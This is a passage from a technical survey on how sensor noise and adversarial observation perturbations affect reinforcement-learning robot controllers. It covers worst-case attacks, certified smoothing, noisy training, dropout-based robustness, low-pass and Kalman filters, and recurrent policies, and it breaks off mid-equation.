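Noise tests on camera policies trained with rewards can give mild results too. Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, simulated four small wheeled robots exploring a corridor. A network compressed each 64-by-64-pixel image to 32 numbers, and a second, very small network used them to choose one of four commands: forward, left, right or stop. The second network first learned basic steering from labelled images. Evolutionary methods then adjusted it to earn more reward, mainly for moving forward without collisions.

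The finished policies were tested with Gaussian noise at 5%, 10% and 15% of the signal range, or about 13, 26 and 38 on a scale of 0 to 255. The better of the two camera policies, trained with the *cross-entropy method*, performed only marginally worse even at 15%. Maps of the robots' paths over 100 episodes changed little at 5% noise and showed the robots keeping slightly closer to one wall at 10% and 15%.

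The design of the policy probably helped. It compresses the camera input to 32 numbers, which discards much of the fine detail where pixel noise appears. It also chooses from only four commands, so a small error changes its choice only when two commands were almost equally likely.

Robots could also continue after a collision during the tests, and exploration was measured by the parts of the corridor they reached. In a separate test without added noise, Díez and Aznar permanently stopped any robot that collided, and the same policy visited only 11.5 of 22 sectors, down from 20.4. A few extra collisions caused by noise might therefore hardly affect the robots' paths when they can recover, but could matter a great deal if each collision stops a robot for good.

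For comparison, noise of the same percentages was added to the distance readings of robots with laser scanners. Equal percentages do not make the two tests equally hard. For a scanner with a range of 12 metres, 5% noise has a standard deviation of 60 centimetres, which is large in a corridor two metres wide. The policy also receives far fewer distance readings than pixels, so it has less data with which to average out the errors. A larger loss of performance with the scanner would therefore not show that cameras are the more reliable sensor.

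## Why surviving random noise does not mean surviving the worst case

The tests described so far mostly use random errors, which often cancel across readings. A *worst-case perturbation*, also called an adversarial attack, is an error of limited size chosen to do the most harm. A policy can lose almost no performance to random noise and still fail under a worst-case error of the same size. In theory, the gap between the two effects grows with the number of readings, so it is largest for cameras.

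### The gap for a linear policy

Suppose a policy calculates one action from d readings by multiplying each reading by a fixed gain and adding the results:

a = g·o = g₁o₁ + g₂o₂ + … + g_d o_d

The gains form a vector g of length ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + … + g_d²). An error ε in the readings changes the action by g·ε = g₁ε₁ + … + g_dε_d. If ε is Gaussian noise, the terms of this sum are independent and their variances add, so the change has a standard deviation of σ‖g‖.

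The noise vector's length is about σ√d, because its squared length is the sum of d squared errors that average σ² each. An error of the same length that points along g is largest in the readings with the largest gains, and its signs match those of the gains, so every term pushes the action the same way. This error changes the action by its length times the length of g, or σ√d‖g‖, which is √d times the typical change from random noise.

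√d is about 4 for HalfCheetah's 17 readings and about 388 for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. An aimed error averaging 0.07 of a brightness level per pixel would therefore change a linear policy's action about as much as pixel noise with a σ of 25.5 on the 255 scale. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it could not record an error that small.

Random noise affects the action less than the worst case does because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction. Only about 1/388 of the length of the image noise lies along g, and the rest has no effect on this action.

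Many published tests limit the error in each reading separately to at most some amount r. The worst error for a linear policy then shifts every reading by the full r, up or down depending on the sign of that reading's gain. If there are d readings and all their gains have the same size, this error changes the action √(3d) times as much as uniform random errors between −r and r typically do, or about 7 times as much for 17 readings. If only one reading has a nonzero gain, the factor is √3, or about 1.7.

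Real policies differ from this picture. HalfCheetah has six motors, and an error aimed at one of them may do little to the others, while random noise disturbs all six. Measured by the overall change in the six commands, the ratio for 17 readings is between 1.7 and 4.1, depending on the Jacobian. Limits on the commands reduce the ratio further, because a motor already at full power cannot be pushed higher.

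The gap widens when the error persists over time. In the earlier example, where each step leaves 90% of the previous displacement, constant errors built up to more than four times the displacement that independent errors produced. With 17 readings, an error that points along g at every step would therefore displace the robot about 18 times as far as white noise of the same size.

The curvature of the boundary between classes also matters. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied networks that sort inputs into classes, as a policy does when it chooses between a few commands. They proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest harmful error to change the class. Noise of that length moves the input a long way parallel to the boundary, so even a gentle bend can affect whether the class changes.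 Their estimates were nevertheless accurate for the deep image networks they tested.

### Random and worst-case errors on the same policies

By 2020, researchers knew that small, deliberately chosen errors could defeat learned policies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized the problem as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. At each step, an adversary replaces the state the policy observes with one from a permitted set of nearby states. The policy acts on the replacement, but the robot's true state does not change.

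In the partially observable tasks described earlier, errors follow fixed probabilities. Here the adversary tailors them to the policy, which can reverse the ranking of two policies. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best with exact readings receives no reward, because the adversary can make every one of its actions wrong. A policy that ignores its readings and acts at random still receives some reward.

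They also tested a simulated humanoid with 376 readings, allowing each one to be off by at most 0.075 after normalization. A policy trained by PPO scored 5,271 with exact readings, 5,648 with random errors and 884 with the most harmful errors the researchers found. Anyone who ran only the random test would have concluded that errors of this size do not hurt performance. The small rise under random errors may come from a few bad episodes among the noise-free runs, which varied much more.

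*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes a stronger test, which uses reinforcement learning to train the adversary. The adversary earns reward whenever the robot loses it, and it needs no access to the policy's internals. These are the average returns of PPO policies over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Readings | Limit per reading | Exact readings | Random errors | Learned adversary |
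|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |

The negative returns mean the adversary made the cheetah and the ant run backwards. HalfCheetah's loss under random errors was 23%, compared with 84% in the Robust Gymnasium test, but the two tests used different policies and may have scaled the readings differently.

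The adversary reduced each robot's return by 2.3 to 15 times as much as random errors did. The ratio was highest for Ant, which has by far the most readings, and this is consistent with the √d argument. However, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have the same number of readings but ratios of 4.8 and 2.3, so d alone does not predict the loss. Return is not proportional to the error in the action, and once a robot has stopped, further errors can reduce its return only slightly.

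*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared random errors with errors from a trained adversary on simulated versions of two commercial four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Each robot had 34 readings, and the errors were limited to 0.025. On Aliengo, random errors lowered the average reward per step by 1.5%, while the adversary lowered it by 33.9%. On ANYmal, the adversary lowered it by 45.4%.

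The Aliengo loss was 23 times as large under the adversary, well above √34 (about 6). One likely reason is that the loss from small random noise grows with the square of the action error, as the earlier expansion showed. Another is that errors the adversary chooses can build up over many steps.

These policies were already unreliable. With exact readings, Aliengo fell in 0.46% of control steps, or about once every two seconds at 100 steps per second. The adversary tripled that rate, while random errors hardly changed it.

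The same paper illustrates why it matters which readings an attack changes. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards. It wavered but arrived when an attack spread errors evenly over all the readings. Under another attack with the same limit on total error, but concentrated on the readings for the area in front, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

Cameras show the widest gap. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, tested OpenVLA, the vision-language-action model from the previous section, on 40 simulated tasks. They limited how far any pixel value could change on the 255 scale and compared uniform random errors with chosen ones. With unchanged images, the model failed in 23.5% of episodes. With changed images, it failed this often:

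| Largest change per pixel value | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.3% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 90.7% |
| 8 | 23.9% | 100% |

Each average covers about 2,000 episodes, and at that sample size chance could explain all the differences in results between images with random errors and unchanged images. The chosen errors had a clear effect even at the lowest limit. At a limit of 4, a slightly longer search raised the failure rate from 90.7% to 100%. Changing less than a tenth of the image was almost as effective.

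In the tests by Guo and colleagues, OpenVLA almost always failed under random noise with a σ of 70. The chosen errors did comparable damage with changes of at most 4, about a seventeenth of that size. This is a rough comparison between two studies, and neither looked for the smallest error that would cause complete failure.

All these figures describe the worst errors somebody found, and worse ones may exist. On HalfCheetah, the strongest earlier attack left the PPO policy with a return of 489, but the learned adversary reduced it to −660. The search behind the OpenVLA figures tried to alter the model's internal summary of the image rather than the robot's actions, so a search aimed at the actions might succeed with smaller changes.

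### What Doyle showed in 1978

Even a controller that is optimal for Gaussian noise can fail when the robot differs slightly from the controller's model of it. Control engineers learned this from the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) problem, in which a linear system has Gaussian disturbances and sensor noise, and the controller must minimize the expected sum of squared state errors and squared motor effort. The optimal controller uses a *Kalman filter* to estimate the state from the noisy readings and a model of the system, then applies fixed gains to turn the estimate into a command.

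Engineers had proved that if a controller can observe the whole state exactly, and so needs no filter, the optimal gains keep the system stable even when the motor responds only a little more than half as strongly as expected. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no safety margin, however small, is guaranteed once the controller depends on a filter.

The proof is the problem with two state variables and one noisy sensor that Venkataraman and Seiler later used. The optimal controller depends on two numbers:

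f = 2 + √(4 + q),  h = 2 + √(4 + s)

Here q is the penalty on state errors relative to motor effort, and s is the strength of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise. The controller multiplies its state estimates by f, and the filter corrects those estimates by h times the difference between the actual reading and the expected one. If the motor responds m times as strongly as the model assumes, the system can be stable only if

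1 + (1 − m)fh > 0, which means m < 1 + 1/(fh)

When q and s are both 1, fh is about 18, and a motor 5.6% too strong makes the system unstable. When both are 1,000, fh is about 1,135, and a motor only 0.09% too strong does the same. Larger values shrink the margin towards zero. Doyle remarks that engineers had often made these same adjustments, lowering the penalty on motor effort and assuming stronger disturbances, hoping to make their designs less sensitive.

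This controller has the lowest possible expected cost on this task with this noise, so a test at the noise level it was designed for would rank it first. The test could not reveal the weakness because it changes only the sensor readings, not the motor.

Venkataraman and Seiler showed that reinforcement learning can have the same problem. The policy their random search found becomes unstable if the motor is slightly too strong or about 4% too weak.

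Their second example is less contrived. It resembles an aircraft or robot with a slow overall motion and a lightly damped vibration, and it is stable without any controller. They ran the random search 100 times. The resulting policies had fairly similar scores, 6% to 21% worse than the optimum, but their safety margins, which measure how much model error they can tolerate, ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

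To fix this, Venkataraman and Seiler vary the motor's strength during training. They multiply the command by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b. With b = 0.2, for example, the motor responds anywhere from 20% too weakly to 20% too strongly. A policy that becomes unstable at 10% excess strength then scores very badly in some trials, so the search rejects it.

Both examples used values of b up to 0.5. Larger values gave larger margins but worse performance on the original task, so b lets the designer choose how much performance to give up for safety. Adding noise to the command would not have the same effect, because added noise cannot make a stable linear system unstable, while a change in motor strength can.

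### What Gaussian noise can guarantee

Gaussian noise can provide a guarantee against worst-case errors if the robot's software keeps adding it during normal operation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call this *policy smoothing*. At every step, the software adds fresh noise δ to the observation before the policy π receives it:

action = π(o + δ),  δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

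Suppose the policy succeeds with probability p when it runs with this noise. An adversary then adds further errors e₁, e₂ and so on to the observations, and may choose each one in response to everything that has happened so far in the episode. The only restriction is on their total length:

√(‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖² + …) ≤ B

Kumar and colleagues prove that the probability of success is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

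where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If B = σ, the guaranteed success rate is Φ(0.645), or about 0.74. It falls to 0.36 for B = 2σ and 0.09 for B = 3σ.

The guarantee works because the added noise partly hides the adversary's error. Two normal distributions with standard deviation σ overlap heavily if their centres are close together, so an outcome that is very likely under one cannot be very unlikely under the other. In the worst possible task, success depends only on whether the first noisy reading stays below a threshold. The adversary then does best to use all of B on that reading, which lowers the success rate exactly to the bound. Kumar and colleagues prove that no adversary can push the success rate below the bound on any task, even by reacting to the robot.

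B limits the total error over the whole episode, so the guarantee is narrow. An episode with 17 readings and 1,000 steps has 17,000 separate errors. If they are all equal, their total length is √17,000, or about 130, times the size of one. If B = σ = 0.1 radians, the guarantee covers a constant error of less than 0.001 radians in each reading. Kumar and colleagues shortened the video game Pong to a single point, about 100 steps, because their guarantees did not extend well to a full game.

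The tester also has to estimate p from a limited number of episodes. If 95 of 100 succeed, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 0.89, which guarantees a success rate of only 0.59 when B = σ. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each estimate.

The experiments used four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and two video games. The policies were also trained with the noise. In pole balancing and Pong, the guaranteed performance of the smoothed policy was higher than the measured performance of an ordinary policy under attack. Under direct attack, the smoothed policies did much better than the guarantee required, but the attack may have been weak.

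Related methods give guarantees about the return. *CROP* (2021) derives lower limits on its average and percentiles, and *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimization to compute a limit on the average directly.

The guarantee applies only to the policy that runs with the noise added. In an ordinary noise test, the tester adds noise, measures the success rate and then switches the noise off before the robot goes to work. A score of 95% in such a test guarantees nothing about the robot's worst case without the noise. To keep the guarantee, the operator has to leave the noise on and accept a lower success rate. If the robot succeeds 98% of the time without noise and 95% with it, leaving the noise on adds three failures per hundred episodes, even if no adversary ever appears.

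A sensor's own noise could in principle serve the same purpose, but only if it were white and Gaussian with a known σ, which it rarely is.

### When random noise is the fairer test

Nobody chooses a worn encoder's errors to disrupt the controller. For a linear policy with 17 readings, random noise changes the action as much as an error of the same typical length, chosen to change the action most, on only about one step in 27,000. At 50 steps per second, that happens about once every nine minutes, and the errors at the next step are independent. With a camera image, the noise would have to reach 388 standard deviations to match the chosen error, which will never happen. A worst-case test may therefore measure the effect of errors that ordinary sensor noise would never cause.

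*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes a random noise test because random noise can stand in for small measurement errors and, since it does not depend on the policy, tests tolerance of errors that nobody designed. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) extends the state-adversarial description to random errors, partly to represent inaccurate sensors.

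Choosing a policy by its worst case can also mean accepting a lower reward when sensor errors are random. The 2021 HalfCheetah comparison included a version of PPO trained to keep its actions steady when its readings are slightly wrong. It scored 3,028 under the learned adversary, where ordinary PPO scored −660. With random errors, however, it scored only 3,619, against 5,486 for ordinary PPO, so the ordinary policy is the better choice for a robot that will meet only random sensor noise.

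A worst-case test is more useful when two policies do equally well under random noise. In the 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary PPO and a steadier version scored 4,480 and 4,475 on Walker2d with random errors. Under the most harmful errors found, they scored 914 and 2,076. With exact readings, the steadier policy's return was about 3% lower than ordinary PPO's.

Doing well against one adversary does not prove general robustness either. In the driving study, a method that had resisted errors computed from its policy sometimes changed its actions by more than 0.2 under random noise, while the changes from the study's own method never exceeded 0.15. Wibowo and colleagues also warn that a system that tolerates one tested change may not tolerate another, even when both affect the same part of the system.

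The case for random testing is also weaker when errors last or affect many readings together. Fawzi and colleagues calculated that if an adversary can choose only among a random 1% of the possible directions, the shortest error that harms a linear classifier is ten times as long as the worst case, compared with about 388 times for a random error in a colour image. A lens smear or moving shadow changes many pixels in a pattern, and a robot that works for years will meet many such patterns. Some may happen to point in a harmful direction, and a smear lasts until someone cleans the lens.

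A tester can search for the most harmful errors among only those a robot could plausibly meet. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for the ANYmal robot in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, because they thought random noise was not enough to find subtle weaknesses. They left the joint readings exact, since modern encoders have negligible errors, and altered the estimate of the body's orientation, which is often noticeably wrong on real robots. They also limited how fast the errors could change, because an unrestricted search produced errors that jumped between extremes, unlike those they had recorded.

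The search also controlled the robot's speed commands and the pushes applied to it. It found mild combinations that made ANYmal fall on flat ground, although its controller was one of the most robust available and had already run in an underground robotics competition. Because pushes and commands contributed to the simulated falls, the falls do not show what orientation errors would do alone. Shi and colleagues also validated the method on the real robot, without pushes.

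## Making controllers tolerate noise: noisy training, filters and memory

The standard way to make a policy tolerate sensor noise is to train it on noisy readings. Designers can also filter the readings before the policy receives them, or give the policy a memory so that it can compare each reading with earlier ones.

### How training noise lowers gains

Adding noise during training requires only a small change to the training program. At every step, the simulator supplies exact sensor readings, the program adds new random errors to them, and the policy chooses an action based on the noisy readings. The simulator then moves the robot and computes the reward from the robot's true state. After many steps, the learning algorithm updates the policy so that actions that earned more reward become more likely given similar noisy readings.

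A high gain turns sensor errors into large false movements, which reduce reward, so the algorithm tends to lower the gain. In the earlier cart example, sensor noise of 0.2 lowers the best gain from 1 to 0.39. The lower gain also corrects real displacements more slowly. With an exact sensor, the variance of the cart's position would be 0.016 at this gain, compared with 0.010 at a gain of 1.

Bishop derived a general form of this effect in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). The result concerns supervised learning, in which a network f learns to produce a known target y for each input x. If the training program adds a small Gaussian error ε to the input, the average squared error is approximately

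E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how steeply the output changes with each input. The approximation omits a second-derivative term that nearly averages out once the network fits its data well. Small input noise therefore penalizes steep functions, and the penalty grows with σ².

For example, suppose the target equals the input, and the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3. Without noise, the best straight line has a slope of 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the slope is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9, and with noise of standard deviation 0.3, it is 0.5. As the noise grows further, the slope approaches zero.

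In a closed loop, the gain cannot always shrink that far. For the unstable version of the cart, whose displacement grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, the best gain never falls below about 0.37, however noisy the sensor is. A false action also changes the next readings, so the penalty for a high gain includes all the later effects of false actions on the robot.

Reinforcement learning also has no list of correct actions to copy, so the algorithm has to discover good actions from rewards, and noise makes those rewards vary more. But the false movements take the robot into states it would otherwise seldom visit, and the policy can learn to recover from them. Bishop's result doesn't include either effect.

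### Choosing the training noise

The training settings that Lyu and colleagues used for the Unitree G1 humanoid show how much the noise can differ between readings:

| Reading | Range of the random error |
|---|---|
| Forward, sideways and vertical speed of the body | ±0.5 m/s |
| Turning rate of the body | ±0.2 rad/s |
| Direction of gravity (a vector of length 1) | ±0.05 |
| Joint angle | ±0.0001 rad |
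| Joint speed | ±0.03 rad/s |

The joint angles also have the encoder bias described earlier. The noise is set by far the highest for body speed. If the errors are uniform, their standard deviation is 0.29 metres per second, more than a third of the 0.8 metres per second at which the robot walked in several tests. The policy receives the last five speed readings, and averaging them would reduce the standard deviation to 0.13 metres per second. On the real robot, the speed comes from a laser scanner and motion-tracking software, because calculating it by adding up accelerations would cause drift.

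OpenAI's robot hand is a well-known early example of training with both brief and lasting sensor errors. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a five-fingered hand learned in simulation to turn a block in its palm. Training added one Gaussian error that stayed fixed for each episode and another that was redrawn at every step. The policy had a memory, so it had some chance of detecting the fixed error from how the block responded. The simulation also varied friction, masses and other physical properties. Leaving sensor noise out of training hurt the real hand's performance less than leaving out the physical variation, probably because an accurate motion-capture system supplied the positions.

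A policy's score at its training noise level may be a poor predictor of its performance at other levels. Testers can check this by training policies at several noise levels and testing each one at all of them. Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, did this for a cylinder in a simulated flow. The controller reads 12 pressure sensors behind the cylinder and reduces drag by blowing and sucking fluid through two small jets. They trained 20 controllers at each noise level and tested them at noise levels (σ) from 0 to 1, expressed as a fraction of the average pressure.

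The amount of noise in training hardly mattered for test noise up to σ = 0.5, and the controllers trained without noise were slightly more robust overall. The amount of noise in testing mattered more. One controller trained without noise reduced drag by 18.4% when tested without noise, 17.8% at σ = 0.1, 14.2% at σ = 0.5 and 13.1% at σ = 1. Testing it only at σ = 0.1 would not have revealed that it lost nearly a quarter of its benefit at σ = 0.5.

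This is still a high tolerance for noise, because once the controller has calmed the flow, noise of 0.1 is more than five times as large as the variation in the pressures. Paris and colleagues suggest that the errors partly cancel because they are independent, and that the controller can correct a wrong action at the next step.

The training level mattered much more in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), where the disturbance was missing sensors. One policy trained with a 10% chance of losing each sensor, so it usually had about 103 working sensors and rarely fewer than 80. It performed poorly when only a few sensors were left, whichever ones they were, and a test at 10% loss could not have revealed this. A controller can also fail when it meets less disturbance than it trained with, as the Khepera light seeker did after evolving under doubled noise.

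### Roll-Drop: random errors inside the network

Designers may not have the measurements they need to choose a noise level for every sensor. In *Roll-Drop*, Campanaro, De Martini and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid needing them by disturbing the policy's network instead of its sensor readings. They used *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units.

In supervised learning, dropout is active while the program updates the network, and it commonly switches off 20% to 50% of the units. Roll-Drop uses dropout only while the simulated robot is collecting experience, and the full network then learns from that experience. At each step, each of the 256 units in one layer has a 0.01% chance of switching off. The policy acts 50 times per second, so on average one unit switches off about every 0.8 seconds.

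Although these errors are rare, a missing unit alters the robot's action and so its posture, and the policy has to continue from that posture. According to Campanaro and colleagues, the policy develops reflexes for recovering from dangerous states. The method could therefore help mainly by giving the policy practice in recovery, even if it does not lower the gains.

The Roll-Drop experiments used a four-legged Unitree A1, trained on flat ground and tested in simulation on slightly rough ground, with 100 runs at each noise level. A run counted as a success if the robot walked at least one metre in the commanded direction without falling. With up to 25% noise, the Roll-Drop policy succeeded in 80% of runs, while every other policy in the comparison succeeded in less than 40%.

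The noise in this test was uniformly distributed and proportional to each reading. At 25%, a joint speed of 4 radians per second could be wrong by up to 1 radian per second, but the reading for a joint at rest was still exactly zero. The test therefore did not reproduce the problem on the Mini Pupper, where noise makes stationary legs appear to move.

None of the competing policies in the comparison had trained with sensor noise, so the test cannot show whether Roll-Drop is a good substitute for noisy training. The policies also shared a single random seed, so part of Roll-Drop's lead may come from a lucky training run. Campanaro and colleagues also trained five policies with Roll-Drop and five without. The Roll-Drop policies' rewards were higher on average and varied less, but this second comparison covered only training rewards.

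The researchers then tested two policies on a real A1, one trained with Roll-Drop and one without. They trained both with a motor stiffness setting of 20 and lowered it to 15 on the robot. The Roll-Drop policy kept its balance, but the other could not stand. They added no sensor noise, so the trial is evidence of tolerance to a change in motor stiffness but does not confirm the 80% figure on hardware.

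### What training noise costs

Noisy training often makes a policy worse when its readings are accurate. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024), robots steered by laser scanner on maps with noisy areas of different sizes. These were the success rates with and without training noise:

| Method and training | No noise | Largest noisy area |
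|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained without noise | 83.0% | 35.2% |
| PPO, trained with noise | 68.0% | 54.0% |
| TD3, trained without noise | 87.2% | 51.4% |
| TD3, trained with noise | 69.6% | slightly below 54.0% |

With training noise, PPO scored 15 percentage points lower on the clean map and about 19 points higher on the noisiest one. For a robot that ran only on these two maps, the noise-trained policy would be the better choice only if more than 44% of runs were on the noisy map. TD3, an improved version of DDPG, lost nearly 18 points on the clean map and gained less than three on the noisiest, so training it with noise would rarely be worthwhile.

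Too much randomness in training can keep a policy from learning its task. In the Roll-Drop study, some policies trained with ordinary dropout of 1% to 10% learned to stand still, which avoided the penalty for falling while earning some reward. Campanaro and colleagues think the dropout kept the network from learning how its actions depended on its inputs. When they lowered the dropout to 0.1%, the robot walked again.

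A policy can also learn to ignore a noisy sensor, as an SAC policy did when Raffin and colleagues trained it with one noisy reading. This doesn't hurt performance if the other readings contain the same information. But if someone later installs a better sensor, the policy will keep ignoring it until the policy is trained further.

### When training noise makes everything worse

Training a controller with noise does not always improve its performance, even under noise. In a 2022 study of a cart balancing a pole, Glossop trained PPO and a method designed for robustness for a million steps at several noise levels, expecting noisy training to produce a more general controller. According to Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, the controllers trained with observation noise instead did worse at every test noise level than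 those trained without it.

This is surprising because noisy training helped in other studies. It made the plane in the 1990 missile experiment and Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing arm more reliable, and it protected the vision-language-action model in *RobustVLA* from image noise.

In principle, a noise-trained policy should do at least as well as a clean-trained one at its own training noise level. If both use the same network, noisy training could have found the clean-trained policy's weights, so if those weights earn more reward under the noise, training missed a better policy. Exploration noise complicates this argument slightly, since the best policy with random actions may not be the best without them. Still, the cart-pole result probably reflects a failure of learning, and it does not show that tolerating noise is impossible on that task.

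Whether training noise is worth this difficulty may depend on how much sensor noise degrades a policy trained without it. In Glossop's tests, controllers trained without disturbances already tolerated white noise on their readings fairly well, so noisy training could improve them only slightly. The same was true of the flow controller. Noisy training could help the SAC policy that relied on one unnecessary reading much more.

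Rodić's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, also fits this explanation. In its pole-balancing tests, PPO's return fell from nearly 500 without noise to about 160 at σ = 0.5, while PPO trained with noise kept a larger share of its return over the sweep. But the two studies also used different rewards. Glossop penalized every deviation from the target position, while Rodić required only that the pole stay up, so a policy that swayed cautiously would lose less reward in Rodić's task.

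No one has tested these explanations directly. A researcher could do so by continuing the noisy training for much longer, or by starting with a policy trained without noise and raising the noise gradually. If the gap disappeared, slow learning would be the likely cause.

Bordne and Biedenkapp looked for the cause in *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning. To measure it, they gave the network a new set of targets and a fixed number of training steps. Its plasticity is the share of the initial error that it removes:

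plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

Researchers trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated tasks with different amounts of observation noise. Even mild noise greatly reduced its final performance on the two harder tasks, four-legged running and humanoid walking. The researchers think this confirms the cart-pole finding. However, the final evaluation apparently used the same noise as training, so the drop reflects both the difficulty of learning from noisy observations and the difficulty of acting on them.

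A comparison at equal noise gives better evidence that learning was part of the problem. One version of SAC replaced all its networks with new, untrained ones every 200,000 steps, and it did better than ordinary SAC on the two harder tasks. Averaged over the three tasks, its advantage grew with the noise, but on the humanoid task the advantage disappeared at σ = 0.05, the highest level.

On the four-legged task, most runs that learned nothing had lost nearly all their plasticity. At the highest noise level, ordinary SAC's estimates of future reward also grew out of control. On the easiest task, running on two legs, noise instead left the networks more able to learn, perhaps because it kept them from settling too early on a simple behaviour. So training noise can help or hinder the same algorithm, depending on the task.

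### Low-pass filters

A filter reduces the noise before it reaches the policy. The simplest *low-pass filter* mixes each new reading oₜ with the previous filtered value:

sₜ = (1 − α)sₜ₋₁ + αoₜ

With α = 0.2, this is the filter from the section on test setup, which reduces the standard deviation of white noise to a third. But if a reading changes at a steady rate, the filtered value lags (1 − α)/α steps behind, or four steps here. On a robot that reads its sensors 50 times per second, this is 0.08 seconds, so the filtered angle of a leg swinging at 5 radians per second would be 0.4 radians behind the true one. If the sensor noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the filter would reduce it to about 0.03 radians but add a lag error of 0.4 radians.

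The cart shows how these effects combine. With a gain of 0.9, a sensor noise of 0.2 and disturbances of 0.1, the variance of its position is:

| Weight α of the new reading | Caused by sensor noise | Caused by disturbances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no filter) | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.048 |

A mild filter helps, but a strong one makes the cart less steady than no filter, because the cart moves further before the controller responds to a push. Reducing the gain to 0.39 without a filter would work better than either filter, with a total of 0.026.

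A filter does less harm when the sensor is much faster than the policy. In *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated Valkyrie humanoid to recover from pushes. Its sensors supplied 500 readings per second, but the policy acted only 25 times per second. Before reaching the policy, the readings passed through a filter that increasingly weakens signals above its cutoff of 10 hertz. If the noise is independent at every reading, this filter reduces its standard deviation to about a quarter. It delays the signal from slow movements by about 16 milliseconds, less than half the time between two actions.

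The humanoid coped with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 on its observations, and Yang and colleagues credit the filter for this. They give no success rate under noise and no result without the filter, and they used the same σ for readings with different units, so the test does not measure how much the filter helped.

On the G1, Lyu and colleagues needed much heavier filtering for one input, an estimate of the outside forces on the robot that a program calculates from its motion and motor commands. Making the program react faster improves the estimate but also lets in more sensor noise. On the real robot, they set the program to cover about 63% of a sudden change in a third of a second, then applied a filter with a cutoff of 1 hertz. These settings suit a steady load, such as a weight in one hand. They acknowledge that the estimate responds late to sudden pushes and foot impacts.

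If the robot will have a filter, the policy should train with the same filter. Otherwise the policy learns to act on current readings and then receives readings that the filter has delayed.

### Kalman filters

A low-pass filter cannot distinguish real movement from noise. A Kalman filter does better by predicting where the robot should be and comparing the prediction with the reading, but it needs a model of how the robot moves and an estimate of the noise level.

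For the cart, let m be the predicted position, M the variance of the prediction's error, and y the new reading. The filter calculates

K = M / (M + σ_n²)

new estimate = m + K(y − m)

new variance = (1 − K)M

K is the *Kalman gain*, the fraction of the difference between the reading and the prediction that the filter adds to the prediction. It is close to 1 if the sensor is much more accurate than the prediction, and close to 0 if the sensor is much less accurate.

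Suppose the filter predicts a position of 0.30 with a variance of 0.0256, and the sensor reads 0.50 with a noise variance of 0.04. Then K = 0.0256 / 0.0656 = 0.39, and the new estimate is 0.30 + 0.39 × 0.20 = 0.378. Its variance is 0.61 × 0.0256 = 0.0156, so its standard deviation is 0.125. This is smaller than both the prediction's 0.16 and the sensor's 0.20, because the estimate combines the two.

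If the motor can move the cart by at most 0.1 per step, the controller moves it back by 0.1, and the next prediction is 0.278. Random disturbances add 0.01 to the prediction's variance, which brings the variance back to 0.0256, and the cycle repeats.

The Kalman gain of 0.39 is also the best gain for the cart without a filter. Without a motor limit, the controller can cancel the whole estimated displacement at each step, so the filter always predicts a position of zero. The estimate is then 0.39 times the reading, which a controller with no memory can also compute. On this task, noisy training alone could therefore produce the best possible controller. Memory is more useful when earlier readings contain information that the current one lacks, for example when a motor needs several steps to make a correction or when the robot has no speed sensor.

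The Kalman filter assumes white noise and a correct model. A constant sensor bias passes through it, so the estimate for the cart is off by the full bias. Doyle's 1978 example showed that a controller with such a filter can become unstable when the motor is only slightly stronger than in the model.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent network can learn its own filter during training. It keeps a list of numbers, called its *hidden state*, from one step to the next. In a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a common type, each number h changes according to

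hₜ = (1 − uₜ)hₜ₋₁ + uₜh̃ₜ

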